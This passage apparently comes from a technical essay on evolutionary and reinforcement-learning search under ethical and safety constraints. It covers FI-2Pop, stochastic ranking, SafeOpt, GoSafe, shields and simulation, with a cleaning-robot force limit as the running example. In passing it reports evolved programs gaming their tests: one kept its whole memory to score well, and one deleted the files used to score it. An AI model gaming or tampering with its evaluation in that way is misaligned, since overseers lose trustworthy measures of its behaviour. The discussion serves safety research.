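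An adaptive penalty replaces the schedule with a rule that responds to the population. The penalty might, for example, fall whenever the best candidate has been permitted for ten rounds and rise whenever it has been forbidden for ten rounds. This rule would eventually take the search from 3 to 6 and then to 10. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, consider adaptive methods more promising than fixed schedules. They point out that a low early penalty works well if the best candidate of all lies near the best permitted one. If it lies far away, the low penalty can draw the search in the wrong direction. The search in the example avoids this only because 6 lies between 3 and 10.

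### Ranking candidates without a penalty

Deb's own method avoids penalties altogether. The search draws two candidates at random and lets the winner breed, according to three rules:

1. A permitted candidate beats a forbidden one.
2. Of two permitted candidates, the fitter wins.
3. Of two forbidden candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

Deb's rules never weigh fitness against violation, so the engineer does not have to decide how much of one offsets the other. The search also does not need to calculate the fitness of forbidden candidates. Deb tested the rules on a problem whose permitted region was a thin crescent covering about 0.7 per cent of the search space. An older penalty method at its lowest setting found no permitted candidate in 11 of 50 runs, while Deb's rules succeeded in all 50.

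The rules are good at bringing a population into the permitted region, but they help less in moving it from one part of that region to another. In the integer example, 4 loses every comparison with 3. A search that began with candidates scattered from 0 to 10 would probably have one at 7 or above and would not need to cross the gap. Deb therefore also tries to keep the population varied. In some runs he used niching, which compares two permitted candidates only if they are close together, so that a good candidate does not eliminate a weaker one elsewhere. With niching and mutation, all 50 runs on a problem with 38 constraints found a better answer than the best one previously published.

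Stochastic ranking, Runarsson and Yao's method, gives forbidden candidates a limited chance to breed. It puts the population in random order, then sweeps through it, comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. If both neighbours are permitted, the fitter ranks higher. If either is forbidden, the method compares them by fitness alone with a probability of 0.45, and by the size of the violation otherwise. It stops after a sweep with no swaps or when it reaches a preset number of sweeps, and the candidates at the top of the list breed. Candidate 4 therefore outranks candidate 3 in 45 per cent of their direct comparisons, and sometimes survives long enough to produce candidate 5. Candidate 6 also outranks candidate 10 in 45 per cent of theirs, but because this is less than half, the ranking tends to favour candidate 10.

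Runarsson and Yao ran stochastic ranking 30 times on each of 13 test problems. On ten of them, its best, median, average and worst results were all better than those of the same search with a rising penalty. A steeper penalty schedule narrowed some gaps but beat the ranking on only one problem. The ranking is also sensitive to its probability setting. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.475 improved results on most problems, but on one the search found a permitted solution in only 6 of 30 runs.

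### Repair, and violation as a second objective

Repair turns a forbidden candidate into a permitted one. If the repair rule picks the nearest permitted number, 4 turns back into 3 and the search gains nothing. If the rule always rounds up, 4 becomes 7 and the search reaches 10. How well repair works therefore depends on how much the engineer knows about where the other permitted candidates are. The company can easily repair a breach of its speed limit by capping the wheel speeds at 0.3 metres per second. It cannot do the same for a controller that presses too hard, because nobody knows which of the 200 weights to change.

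Another approach scores each candidate separately for fitness and violation. One candidate displaces another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The search now holds several candidates at once. It keeps both 3 and 4, because 4 is fitter and 3 has the smaller violation. It can then go on through 5 and 6 to 7, and it ends with two candidates, 10 and 6.

A manager might be glad to see both options if the boundary were a budget, but with an ethical boundary, somebody has to remember that 6 was never permitted. Runarsson and Yao also doubt that this approach makes the problem easier, since the search still has to balance the two objectives. In *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms*, Venkatraman and Yen (2005) postpone the balancing. Their search ignores fitness until it finds a permitted candidate, and only then treats violation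 as a second objective.

### Separate permitted and forbidden populations

The FI-2Pop method (short for "feasible–infeasible two-population") keeps violators but never lets their fitness count. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, describe it as follows:

1. Test every candidate and put it in either the permitted or the forbidden population.
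2. In the permitted population, select parents by fitness alone.
3. In the forbidden population, select parents by how small their violation is, and ignore fitness.
4. Breed candidates only with others from their own population.
5. Test each child and put it in the population where it belongs, whichever one its parents came from.

In the example, 3 produces 4, which joins the forbidden population. There, 4 can produce 5, 5 can produce 6, and 6 can produce 7. Since 7 is permitted, it moves to the permitted population, outscores 3 and leads to 10. The 12 points that 6 would have earned are never used in any comparison.

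This works only if selection in the forbidden population is fairly lenient. If violation is measured as distance from the nearest permitted number, 5 has a larger violation than 4 or 6, so a forbidden population that kept only its best member would never get past 5.

The separation also guards against cheating by programs like the one in Poudel and colleagues' experiment that kept its whole memory. FI-2Pop would put that program in the forbidden population, where its accuracy would not help it get selected and it could not displace a permitted program.

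Kimbrough and colleagues followed one run on a standard test problem with seven variables, using two populations of 50. The search came within about 0.5 per cent of the known best answer by generation 136 and had practically matched it by generation 5,000. The forbidden population produced an average of 3.5 permitted children per generation at the start and 3.3 at the end. A combination of four settings found in the best answer first appeared in the permitted population in generation 20 and then disappeared from it. Six generations later it appeared in the forbidden population, where it persisted and generally became more common, whereas rejecting forbidden candidates outright would have lost it again.

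This is one run on one problem, described by the method's inventors, though they report that it was typical. They expect rejection may do better when the best candidate lies deep inside the permitted region and slightly worse ones lie near its edge, because the forbidden population keeps adding candidates near the edge. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021), a paper on fitting formulas to data, uses FI-2Pop because it needs no penalty tuning or new variation operators and adds little computation.

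Another concern is that candidates just inside an ethical boundary in simulation may cross it in real use. Over the run, the average violation in the forbidden population fell from 0.28 to 0.013, and its permitted children tended to lie just inside the boundary. A controller that presses with 9.9 newtons in simulation passes the company's test, but a small error in the simulator could mean it presses with more than 10 in a real flat. The company could set the simulated limit at 8 newtons, but it would then lose any harmless controllers between 8 and 10.

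### Why connectedness determines the cost

If a mutation can move up to four steps, the search can jump from 3 to 7 and then reach 10, even if forbidden candidates are rejected outright. Three steps would not be enough, because the search would get only from 3 to 6, which is still forbidden. The boundary and the fitness are unchanged, but longer mutations connect two parts of the permitted region that single steps could not.

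A permitted region is connected under a variation operator if the search can get from any permitted candidate to any other through a chain of permitted variants. How much a boundary hinders adaptation depends largely on whether the permitted region is connected, and much less on how many candidates the boundary forbids. Forbidding 4 alone would leave a single-step search stuck at 3, whereas forbidding everything from 0 to 6 would not hinder a search that started at 7. Connectedness does not guarantee success, since each candidate in the chain must also survive selection. If 7 scored only 2, for example, the search would not make the jump from 3.

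Runarsson and Yao's experiments offer some support. On a problem whose permitted region consists of many separate spheres, stochastic ranking found the best answer in all 30 runs. The search did less well when they set the probability to zero, so that every forbidden candidate ranked below every permitted one. The rising penalty, which also tolerates violators early on, did as well as the original ranking. The zero setting did worse on five other problems and about the same on the remaining seven, so tolerating violators often made little difference. Separation cannot explain all the losses, because some of those five problems had permitted regions that were extremely thin, not split into pieces.

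If rejecting candidates that cross the boundary leaves a search stuck, the engineer can either let those candidates reproduce or change the variation operator so that it takes longer steps. Longer steps are easy when the candidates are whole numbers. But a large random change to many of a robot controller's weights will usually ruin it, so the engineer would need an operator that makes several useful changes together. Recombination sometimes does this by combining groups of weights that already work in different parents.

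### Demanding only a threshold

The methods so far all look for the fittest permitted candidate. Minimal-criterion methods instead accept any candidate that passes a threshold, and do not rank the accepted candidates by fitness. They grew out of novelty search, which ignores fitness and selects candidates whose behaviour differs from what has already been found. Novelty search worked well with robots in a closed maze, but did poorly when the robots could leave, because there were endless new ways to wander about outside. In 2010, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* that only candidates meeting a minimal criterion, such as staying in the maze, should be selected for novelty.

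For the cleaning robot, the criterion might require a controller to stay within the 10-newton limit and collect a modest amount of dirt. The search would discard every controller that failed either test and breed the remaining ones that drove most unusually. Collecting extra dirt would bring no advantage, so no controller could gain by using a little more force to collect a lot more dirt. In the integer example, the search would no longer favor 6, and a low score at 7 would no longer block the jump from 3. But the search would still reject candidates that failed the criterion, so if it were limited to single steps, it would remain at 3.

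Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied the threshold for reproduction in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. A creature could reproduce only if it settled on ground whose colours matched its body. They required a match of 75, 87.5 or 95 per cent, or let every creature reproduce, and ran 50 experiments of 350,000 reproductions each. Evolution stagnated when the criterion was very strict and when there was none. Between these extremes, the creatures diversified in an orderly way.

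They also found that a criterion could be very strict even though many creatures met it. The company therefore can't use the share of controllers that pass to judge how much its boundary restricts the search. It can adjust the dirt requirement, which has no moral weight, but it can't relax an ethical limit just to get more variety. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) later evolved mazes and maze-solving agents together, and a single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes.

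### Constrained quality diversity

Quality-diversity methods still select for fitness, but each candidate competes only with others that behave similarly. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) sets out the basic procedure. The engineer divides possible behaviours into a grid, for instance by a cleaning robot's average speed and the time it spends near walls. The search picks a parent from the grid, varies it, scores the child and finds the cell that matches the child's behaviour. The child takes the cell if it is empty or if the child is fitter than the occupant. Fast controllers that collect more dirt therefore don't displace a slow, careful one. Coverage, the share of cells filled, measures variety, and the sum of the occupants' fitness measures variety and quality together.

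Researchers have combined FI-2Pop with MAP-Elites, a widely used version of this procedure. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a version with two grids, one for permitted candidates and one for forbidden ones. The search takes parents from each grid in turn, and forbidden candidates compete for cells on how close they are to being permitted. *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019) builds game levels with a version that keeps a permitted and a forbidden population in each cell.

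*Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems* (2019) instead sorts candidates by how far they breach each constraint. In the integer example, the grid would have cells for violations of 0, 1 and 2 steps. The search would put 3 in the first cell, 4 in the second and 5 in the third. Then 6 would replace 4 in the second cell, and 7 would replace 3 in the first. The search would end with 10 in the first cell, where 6 could never displace it.

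A search can also choose forbidden parents by the children they are likely to have, rather than by their closeness to the boundary. *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation* (2022) trains a model to predict how fit a violator's permitted children will be and how likely it is to have any. This would favour 6 over 4, since 6 can produce 7 while 4 can produce only 3. The method helps the search cross a gap, but it also rewards violators for expected fitness, which FI-2Pop was designed to avoid. If the predictions are too high, a poor line of violators could survive.

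Most of this work concerns games, where a violation might be a level that nobody can finish. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) continues it by combining a grid of level types with rules that allow only tile patterns found in example levels. These methods show how to keep variety within a boundary that a program can check exactly, but ethical boundaries are rarely so easy to check.

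### Search driven by language models

When a language model writes the variants, the usual way to handle a violation is still close to rejection. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), an invalid output gets zero fitness, and the search draws parents from the top fifth of the population with a probability proportional to fitness, so an invalid candidate never becomes a parent. Rejection may hinder the search less than it would with small random mutations, because a language model can change several parts of a program at once and might jump a gap in the permitted region. But *Large Language Model Assisted Automated Algorithm Generation and Evolution via Meta-black-box optimization* (2025) still lists as unsolved both how to make such models satisfy constraints and how to keep candidates diverse when they do.

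Candidates that violate a limit can also be useful without becoming parents. *LLEMA* (Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to design new materials under strict limits on properties such as hardness or stability. The system sorts candidates into a success pool and a failure pool and shows the model examples from both, so that it can learn where the boundary lies. In one of 14 tasks, the material had to exclude toxic elements such as lead, mercury and arsenic. About 19 to 23 per cent of the system's candidates met all the requirements, depending on the language model, compared with at most 1.1 per cent for the six other methods tested. For aerospace materials, however, the system reached 1.5 per cent at best, while one of the other methods reached 7.3 per cent.

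Abhyankar and colleagues also tested parts of the system on four tasks. The language model alone met the requirements 4.4 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of its proposals were already in a database of known materials. Adding a memory of earlier attempts raised the success rate to 15.1 per cent. Evolution with mutation and recombination reached 29.8 per cent, and the full system reached 30.2 per cent, with only 17 per cent known materials. In this case, the share of new materials rose along with the success rate. They did not test removing only the failure pool, so the contribution of the forbidden examples is unknown. Most of the new materials also met the requirements based on predicted properties, not laboratory measurements.

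Limiting the possible edits can also help. In *EvoFSM*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) evolved a research agent's workflow using four operations: add a step, delete a step, change when one step leads to another, or revise the instructions for one step. On a set of hard search questions, the agent answered 51 per cent correctly, compared with 42 per cent when it could rewrite itself freely and 36 per cent when it could not evolve. On four other sets of questions, it beat free rewriting by only 3 to 5 points. The limits were meant to keep the agent stable, not to make it ethical, but the results show that restricting the possible changes need not make a search less adaptive.

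### When keeping violators is unacceptable

A controller that presses too hard can't hurt anyone while it stays in the simulator, but some candidates are dangerous even as stored data. A search for new medicines might forbid poisonous molecules, but its forbidden population would then be a list of poisons that a thief could use. A failure pool like the one in *LLEMA* would have the same problem, even though its members never breed. When stored violators would be dangerous, the search should erase them or avoid generating them.

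A simulation also has to keep the candidate from affecting anything outside it. The program in Lehman and colleagues' collection that deleted the files used to score it did real damage during a test. An evolving AI agent with internet access could do much more, and could harm people it contacted even if its test was called a simulation. If a simulation contained beings that could suffer, running a cruel candidate in it would itself be a violation. The virtual people in the company's simulator are only shapes that register force, but far more complex simulated minds might be able to suffer.

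A less obvious problem is that violators reveal how much performance is lost by keeping to the boundary. In generation 236 of Kimbrough and colleagues' run, the forbidden population contained a candidate that beat the best permitted answer while breaking only one limit, by about 5 per cent. They consider this information valuable because a manager could compare the gain with the cost of relaxing the limit. That makes sense for a budget. With the force limit, the company would learn how much more dirt its robot could collect by pressing harder on people. On Nozick's view of rights as side constraints, that gain would not justify raising the limit, but a manager with a sales target might raise it anyway. Neither Deb's rules nor FI-2Pop requires the fitness of forbidden controllers, so the company can avoid collecting this figure by not calculating their fitness.

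## Searching when a single violation is too many

In the simulator, the company can let a controller press too hard and learn from the result. Once it tests controllers on real people, pressing too hard injures someone. The search then has to find better controllers while testing only those that are very probably harmless, even though nobody has yet worked out which ones are harmful.

Kim and colleagues, who distinguish safety constraints from ordinary ones, give an example from research on rats with spinal cord injuries. The researchers looked for patterns of electrical stimulation that would help the rats move. A bad pattern could set back a rat's recovery, so the researchers could not risk trying even one.

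### The safe optimisation problem

Kim and colleagues give each candidate *x* a noisy score *y(x)*, which is unknown until *x* is tested. The task is to find the highest score while testing only candidates with *y(x)* ≥ *h*, where *h* is the safety threshold. The search starts from a few safe seeds, which are candidates already known to be safe. It also has a safety budget, the number of unsafe tests it may make, which is usually zero or very small. The search ends when it has used up its tests or its safety budget. In *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024) note that medical uses normally allow no unsafe tests, whereas a team tuning a robot can allow as many as it has spare robots.

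In this version, one score measures both performance and safety. That works better for the rats than for the cleaning robot, because the controllers that collect the most dirt may also press hardest. Uchida and colleagues therefore use a separate safety function, and the company would have to do the same.

The formula looks like the one for ordinary constrained optimisation, but it applies to every test and not only to the final answer. Penalties and rejection come too late, since they act on a design only after its trial has broken the constraint. Engineers can often predict whether a design will break an ordinary constraint, for instance by reading a robot's top speed off its motor settings, but they may find out how hard it presses on a hand only by trying it. Methods must also be compared differently, because one that finds a slightly worse controller may be preferable if it hurts fewer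 people during the search.

### How SafeOpt certifies a candidate

SafeOpt, a method from 2015, can declare an untested candidate safe if it is close enough to a safe one. It relies on a number *L*, the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the score can change when the candidate changes by one unit. A candidate *x* counts as safe if

*l(s)* − *L*·*d(s, x)* ≥ *h*

for some candidate *s* already in the safe set. Here *d(s, x)* is the distance between the two candidates, and *l(s)* is a cautious estimate of the score of *s*. It comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each candidate's score along with a margin of uncertainty, and *l(s)* is the lower end of that margin.

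Suppose the company is tuning one setting on its robot, a score below 1 means somebody gets hurt, and *L* is 2. The current setting, 0, has a cautious score of 5. Even if the score fell as fast as *L* allows, it would take (5 − 1)/2 = 2 units to reach the threshold, so every setting up to 2 is safe.

The company now tests setting 2 and gets a cautious score of 4. That certifies another (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 units, up to 3.5. Setting 3.5 scores 2, which certifies another half unit, up to 4. If setting 4 scores 1.2, the next step is only 0.1.

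Suppose that the settings between 4.2 and 6 really are dangerous, and that setting 10 is safe and would score 8, more than anything the company has tested. SafeOpt will never reach setting 10. The score has to fall from *l(s)* to below 1 before the dangerous stretch begins, and it can't fall faster than *L*, so the certified distance always ends before that stretch. The steps get shorter as the search approaches 4.2. More tests or better estimates of the scores below 4.2 would not help.

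In the integer example, a longer mutation let the search cross the gap. Here, a long jump would mean testing a candidate that nobody has shown to be safe. When more than one setting can be adjusted, SafeOpt may find a way around a dangerous region, but only if a continuous safe path exists.

The company also has to choose *L*. If the value is too low, SafeOpt certifies dangerous settings as safe, and if it is too high, the steps shrink and the search stalls. With an *L* of 8, the first safe step in the example would be 0.5 units instead of 2.

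SafeOpt spends some of its tests on widening the safe set. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applies SafeOpt to small four-rotor aircraft, the method considers safe candidates that might beat the best so far or might enlarge the safe set, and tests whichever one has the most uncertain score. A setting at the edge of the safe set can therefore be worth testing even if it is unlikely to score well, because the result helps show whether nearby settings are safe.

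### Violation avoidance

Violation avoidance, an evolutionary method from 2009, compares each new candidate with the most similar one it has already tested. If the tested one was unsafe, the method discards the new candidate and generates another. It makes no assumption about how fast scores change.

In the example, the company has tested settings 0, 2 and 3.5, all safe. A mutation then produces setting 5. Its nearest tested neighbour, 3.5, was safe, so the search runs 5 and somebody gets hurt. From then on, the search rejects every setting above 4.25, because those are closer to 5 than to 3.5. That protects people from the rest of the dangerous stretch, but it also rules out setting 10. If the mutation had produced 10 first, the search would have found the best region without hurting anyone.

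Violation avoidance can therefore cross gaps that stop SafeOpt, but only by risking violations. It also relies on past violations to locate danger, so it offers almost no protection until the first one occurs.

### The 2022 benchmark

Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches, which they say nobody had done before. They tested SafeOpt, violation avoidance, and an ordinary evolutionary search that ignored safety. They also tested Safe-UCB, a relative of SafeOpt that tests the safe candidate with the highest optimistic score, and modified versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB that drop *L* and rely only on the statistical model's cautious estimate. Each method had 100 tests per run and 20 runs per setting.

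The test problems were two landscapes, each with two adjustable numbers. One had a single peak, and the threshold made 95 per cent of the landscape unsafe. The other had four peaks of different heights. The safe areas around three of these peaks, including the highest, were connected when 65 per cent of the landscape was unsafe, but all four were separate when 75 per cent was unsafe.

On the single peak, the methods generally reached the top faster when they started with ten safe seeds instead of two. The methods based on statistical models, except Safe-UCB, also made fewer unsafe tests because they had more data. The evolutionary methods made more, but this may be due to population size rather than the seeds themselves. Kim and colleagues set the population size equal to the number of seeds, and the larger population explored more widely.

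On the four peaks, the location of the seeds mattered most. When all the seeds were around the isolated peak, no method reached the highest one. When they were all around a single peak that the looser threshold connected to the highest, only modified Safe-UCB reached it, and it made many unsafe tests. When the seeds were split between two peaks, violation avoidance reached the highest peak even though all four safe areas were separate.

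Recombination is a likely reason for that success. One group of seeds had a negative first number and a positive second one, and the other group had the reverse. The highest peak lies where both are negative, so a child that takes the negative number from each parent can land near it in one step. This works because each number contributes to the score independently, which is seldom true of the weights in a robot's controller.

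Kim and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a safety budget of zero, so that a run ended at its first unsafe test.

| Method | One peak, zero budget | Four separate peaks, zero budget |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt and Safe-UCB | Reached the top efficiently | Hardly improved on their seeds |
| Modified SafeOpt and modified Safe-UCB | Did worse than with an unlimited budget | Best results, but did not reach the highest peak |
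| Violation avoidance | Did worse than with an unlimited budget | Very poor, because its first unsafe test came early |

On the single peak, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB had an advantage that no company would have, because Kim and colleagues calculated *L* from the complete landscape, including the parts that were too dangerous to test. On the four peaks, an accurate *L* was a disadvantage. The landscape is steepest near its outer edges, so the correct *L* for the whole landscape made the algorithms far too cautious on the gentler slopes where the seeds lay.

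They conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general but could become so with some screening of candidates before each test. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because search with violation avoidance usually ran only slightly fewer unsafe tests than search that ignored safety.

### Adding a certified region to evolution

Uchida and colleagues later combined SafeOpt's rule with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates from a probability distribution and gradually moves and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. Their version estimates *L* from recent tests and uses the estimate to set a certified region around each safe candidate. If a new candidate falls outside all the regions, the search moves it to the nearest edge of one before testing it. The search raises its estimate of *L* when it has little data or has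 just made an unsafe test.

They ran 50 trials on each of several standard problems. On one set of problems with five adjustable numbers, the safe version made no unsafe tests in more than three quarters of the trials, while violation avoidance barely improved on plain CMA-ES. With 20 numbers, the safe version made some unsafe tests early on, when it had too little data to estimate *L* well. On a second set of problems, the typical trial had no unsafe tests, but on the hardest problem the search needed almost twice as many tests to make the same progress.

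Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*, extended the idea to candidates made of yes-or-no choices, such as which drugs to include in a combination. The distance between two candidates is then the number of choices on which they differ. When safety and fitness conflicted, the rival methods reached the limit of 100 unsafe tests, while the new method found the best safe candidate. The team also showed how caution can stop a search. With one setting changed, the method overestimated *L*, so the certified region stopped short of the real boundary.

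These methods still can't safely cross a gap, because the search moves any candidate on the far side back to the near side. They also assume that safety changes gradually. A small change to one of the robot controller's 200 weights might make it turn left instead of right in front of a child, and then no useful *L* exists. The original SafeOpt also scales poorly with the number of weights, because it divides the search space into a grid. Ten possible values for each weight would give 10²⁰⁰ points.

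### Interrupting a trial to cross a gap

SafeOpt treats a trial as either going well or ending in disaster. With a robot, somebody can often stop the trial before disaster. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to reach safe regions that SafeOpt can't.

GoSafe first explores the safe region around its seeds, as SafeOpt does. It then learns which situations a known safe controller can recover from, such as the positions and speeds at which a robot can still brake in time. Finally, it tries controllers from anywhere in the search space, including ones that may be dangerous, and monitors the robot throughout. A backup controller takes over if the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable situations. If the backup is never needed, the new controller is safe from that starting point, and the search can explore the region around that controller.

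In the earlier example, the company could now try setting 10 directly. If that setting proved unsafe, the backup controller would stop the robot before it reached anyone. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method finds the best safe controller anywhere in the search space while avoiding failures with high probability. They demonstrated it on a Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device in which a rotating arm balances a rod. The proof depends on observing danger in time to intervene, so the method would be little use for choosing drug doses if a bad dose could do irreversible damage before any symptom appeared.

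### Constrained Markov decision processes

Judging behaviour moment by moment is normal in reinforcement learning, which usually adjusts one controller, called a policy, after each trial instead of breeding a population. The problem also matters for evolved robots that keep learning in a customer's home.

The standard way to include safety is to use a constrained Markov decision process. At each moment the robot is in some state *s*, such as its position and speed, and takes an action *a*. It then receives a reward *r* and a cost *c*, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. The task is to find the policy that maximises the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a budget *d*. Most versions also give later rewards and costs slightly less weight than earlier ones. For the company, the reward might be dirt collected, and each moment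 of pressing too hard on someone might cost 1.

The budget limits an average, so it has the same weakness as a test of average force. With a budget of 1, the robot could press too hard for one moment in every run, or for 100 moments in one run out of 100. If violations could cause serious injuries, the company would probably prefer to limit the chance that a run contains any violation.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a strict enough limit on the average number of unsafe moments per run also limits the chance of harm. If the average is no more than 0.01, at most one run in 100 can contain any unsafe moments. The reverse does not hold, because a policy that harms someone in only one run out of 1,000, but for 100 moments, averages 0.1 unsafe moments per run. It easily meets a one-in-100 limit on the chance of harm but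 fails the limit on the average. When the team trained policies with the chance of harm as the constraint, learning tended to stall, possibly because each run showed only whether harm had occurred. They instead used a penalty for each moment, with a small extra penalty for getting close to danger.

Their method trained a humanoid robot in simulation to walk, squat and crawl. When walking, the robot broke its safety limits much less often than one trained with a standard method, and it eventually earned about the same reward. A standard method with a penalty also did well on squatting, but only with the right penalty weight, which varied a lot from task to task. The team proves that violations during training stay small with high probability, but acknowledges that its experiments did not meet some of the proof's assumptions, including the required number of trial runs.

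Training a system under constraints does not always stop it from breaking them. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a robot trained this way broke one of its constraints 11.66 per cent of the time on the easiest terrain and 15.14 per cent on the hardest. That may be acceptable for a preference about posture or movement, but not for pressing on a child. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee in theory. It proves that, under its assumptions, every policy tried during learning respects the constraints with a probability of at least 1 − *T*δ, where *T* is the number of rounds and δ is a small chance of error in each. This bound falls as the search gets longer, and would eventually reach zero in a search meant to go on indefinitely.

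### Shields and human intervention

A shield is a check between the policy and the robot's motors. The policy outputs an action, and the shield either lets it through or replaces it with a safe one. The search can then produce any policy, however strange, as long as the shield detects danger in time.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SOOPER that works in this way. It starts with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly. Before each action, it adds the robot's penalties so far for unsafe behaviour to a pessimistic estimate of the penalties still to come if the robot takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches a set limit, the cautious policy takes over. With a limit of 10 and penalties so far of 6, the robot could take an action with an estimate of 3 but not one with an estimate of 5.

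SOOPER learns a model from its real runs, and the new policy practises in that model. A practice run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the new policy then gets only the reward that the cautious policy could be relied on to earn. The new policy therefore does best by finding safe ways to outperform the cautious one. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations that the model predicts poorly. These visits improve the model and gradually reduce the need for the cautious policy.

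Wendl and colleagues tried this on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to a goal. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of its cautious starting policy and kept its safety penalties within the set limit throughout. This is good evidence that a robot can learn a lot in the real world within such a limit. But the limit applied to the expected total penalty, and they leave limits on the chance of entering particular dangerous states to future work.

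Shields can slow learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a safety layer that made it possible to fine-tune a policy on a real robot playing air hockey. The layer also hampered exploration and made learning less efficient, especially early in training.

An evolved controller's fitness would depend on the controller and shield together, so one that constantly steers at people could score well if the shield always turned it away. Its descendants would be dangerous if the shield ever failed. The company should therefore record every intervention and not treat a run as safe merely because nobody got hurt.

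A person can also act as the shield. Lehman describes an approach by Saunders and colleagues (2018) in which a model learns from human overseers to block unsafe actions. The model can then take over some of the oversight, but like any learned model, it is less reliable on controllers that differ from those people saw. Some accidents also happen too fast for a person to react.

### Does safe exploration always need outside knowledge?

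Lehman argues that safe exploration may be impossible without some form of human oversight. Even if the penalty for breaking a vase is correct, a robot that learns only from penalties has to break a vase before the penalty has any effect. To avoid this, he says, the robot seems to need an accurate model of the world that reliably identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of everything that can cause one, or an overseer who steps in while it learns. Each of these requires either a lot of knowledge about the setting or direct human intervention.

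The methods above largely support his claim. SafeOpt and GoSafe both need safe seeds, and SafeOpt also needs a value for *L*. SOOPER needs a cautious policy that somebody else has made safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its method always has a safe policy to choose from, but the proof assumes a set of safe policies from the start. Violation avoidance needs much less knowledge, but it has more accidents as a result.

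*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same trade-off in a more controlled form. With high probability, every policy its method runs after an initial estimation phase is safe. During that phase, policies may break the constraints, but the proof limits how badly and for how long. The estimation phase would be acceptable if a violation meant an overheated motor, but not if it meant an injury.

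Labelled examples are sometimes available because the harm has already happened. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) cites work on treating sepsis with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data instead of trying treatments on patients. But these records cover only treatments that doctors chose, so they provide little evidence about an unusual treatment that a search might propose.

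Some methods need less than Lehman lists. SafeOpt uses a few examples of safe behaviour and a limit on how quickly safety can change, which are much easier to supply than a complete catalogue of dangers. It has no examples of catastrophes and no model that could recognise one. However, it can't move beyond the safe region connected to its seeds. An overseer also doesn't have to watch the search, because the people who choose the seeds, set *L* or write the cautious policy can do so beforehand.

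The argument therefore holds up better if it claims only that a search can't learn which candidates are dangerous from safe tests alone, unless there is already some reason to believe that those tests reveal something about untested candidates. Even *L* is a claim about candidates that nobody has risked testing. Animals are born with fears of things that have never hurt them, but they inherited those fears through generations in which less fearful animals died, so biological evolution is not a counterexample.

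### Simulation first

The usual way to get this knowledge without real damage is to let the accidents happen in a simulator. Lehman describes the common practice of evolving a controller in simulation, then transferring it to a real robot and sometimes evolving it further there. The alternative, embodied evolution, runs in the real world from the start, which avoids the simulator's errors but loses its protection against real accidents.

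Simulation also removes the problem of gaps between permitted regions, because methods such as FI-2Pop can let simulated candidates that violate the constraints reproduce, and only their permitted descendants need to be tested with real people. This is often the most practical option when a search must cross a dangerous region to find its best candidates.

The difficulty is the reality gap, the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and in the world. Lehman warns that a simulator may leave out rare situations that matter for safety. Selection can make this worse, as it does with any loose check. If the simulator underestimates the force of a glancing touch, the search will favour controllers that brush against people whenever doing so helps them collect dirt.

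One remedy is to vary the simulator so that a controller can't depend on its details. Mestres and colleagues changed the friction of the ground, pushed the humanoid at random and introduced errors in its joint sensors. They varied thrust, drag and delays for a small drone. Both policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that moved towards it. This method protects against the kinds of error the engineers chose to vary, but it would not help when a toddler grabs the robot if the simulation never included people grabbing things.

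Another remedy is to leave room for error, as with the stricter force limit in simulation. Wendl and colleagues assume a known limit on how far the real world can differ from the simulator, and require the cautious policy to be safe in every world within that limit. The company could estimate this difference by running some simulated controllers against a dummy hand with a force sensor. If the real force was never more than 3 newtons above the simulated one, the company could keep to its 10-newton limit by accepting only controllers that stay below 7 newtons in simulation. The estimate would be reliable only if the dummy behaved like a person and the tested controllers were typical of the rest.

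A controller that passes all this is a good, safe starting point for careful tests with people, but Lehman points out that an arbitrary mutation of a safe controller may be dangerous, and that in some robots most mutations ruin the behaviour. The company can put each new generation through the simulator and the dummy tests before any of it enters a home. The robot would then adapt more slowly to a new carpet or a new dog, because each improvement would have to be tested first.

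## Restricting which changes can arise

The company would need fewer safety tests if its variation operator rarely produced dangerous controllers. The simplest such operator would mutate every weight except those that stop the robot. Living things also vary within limits, and biologists have studied where those limits come from and how they affect adaptation.

### Developmental constraint and conserved genes

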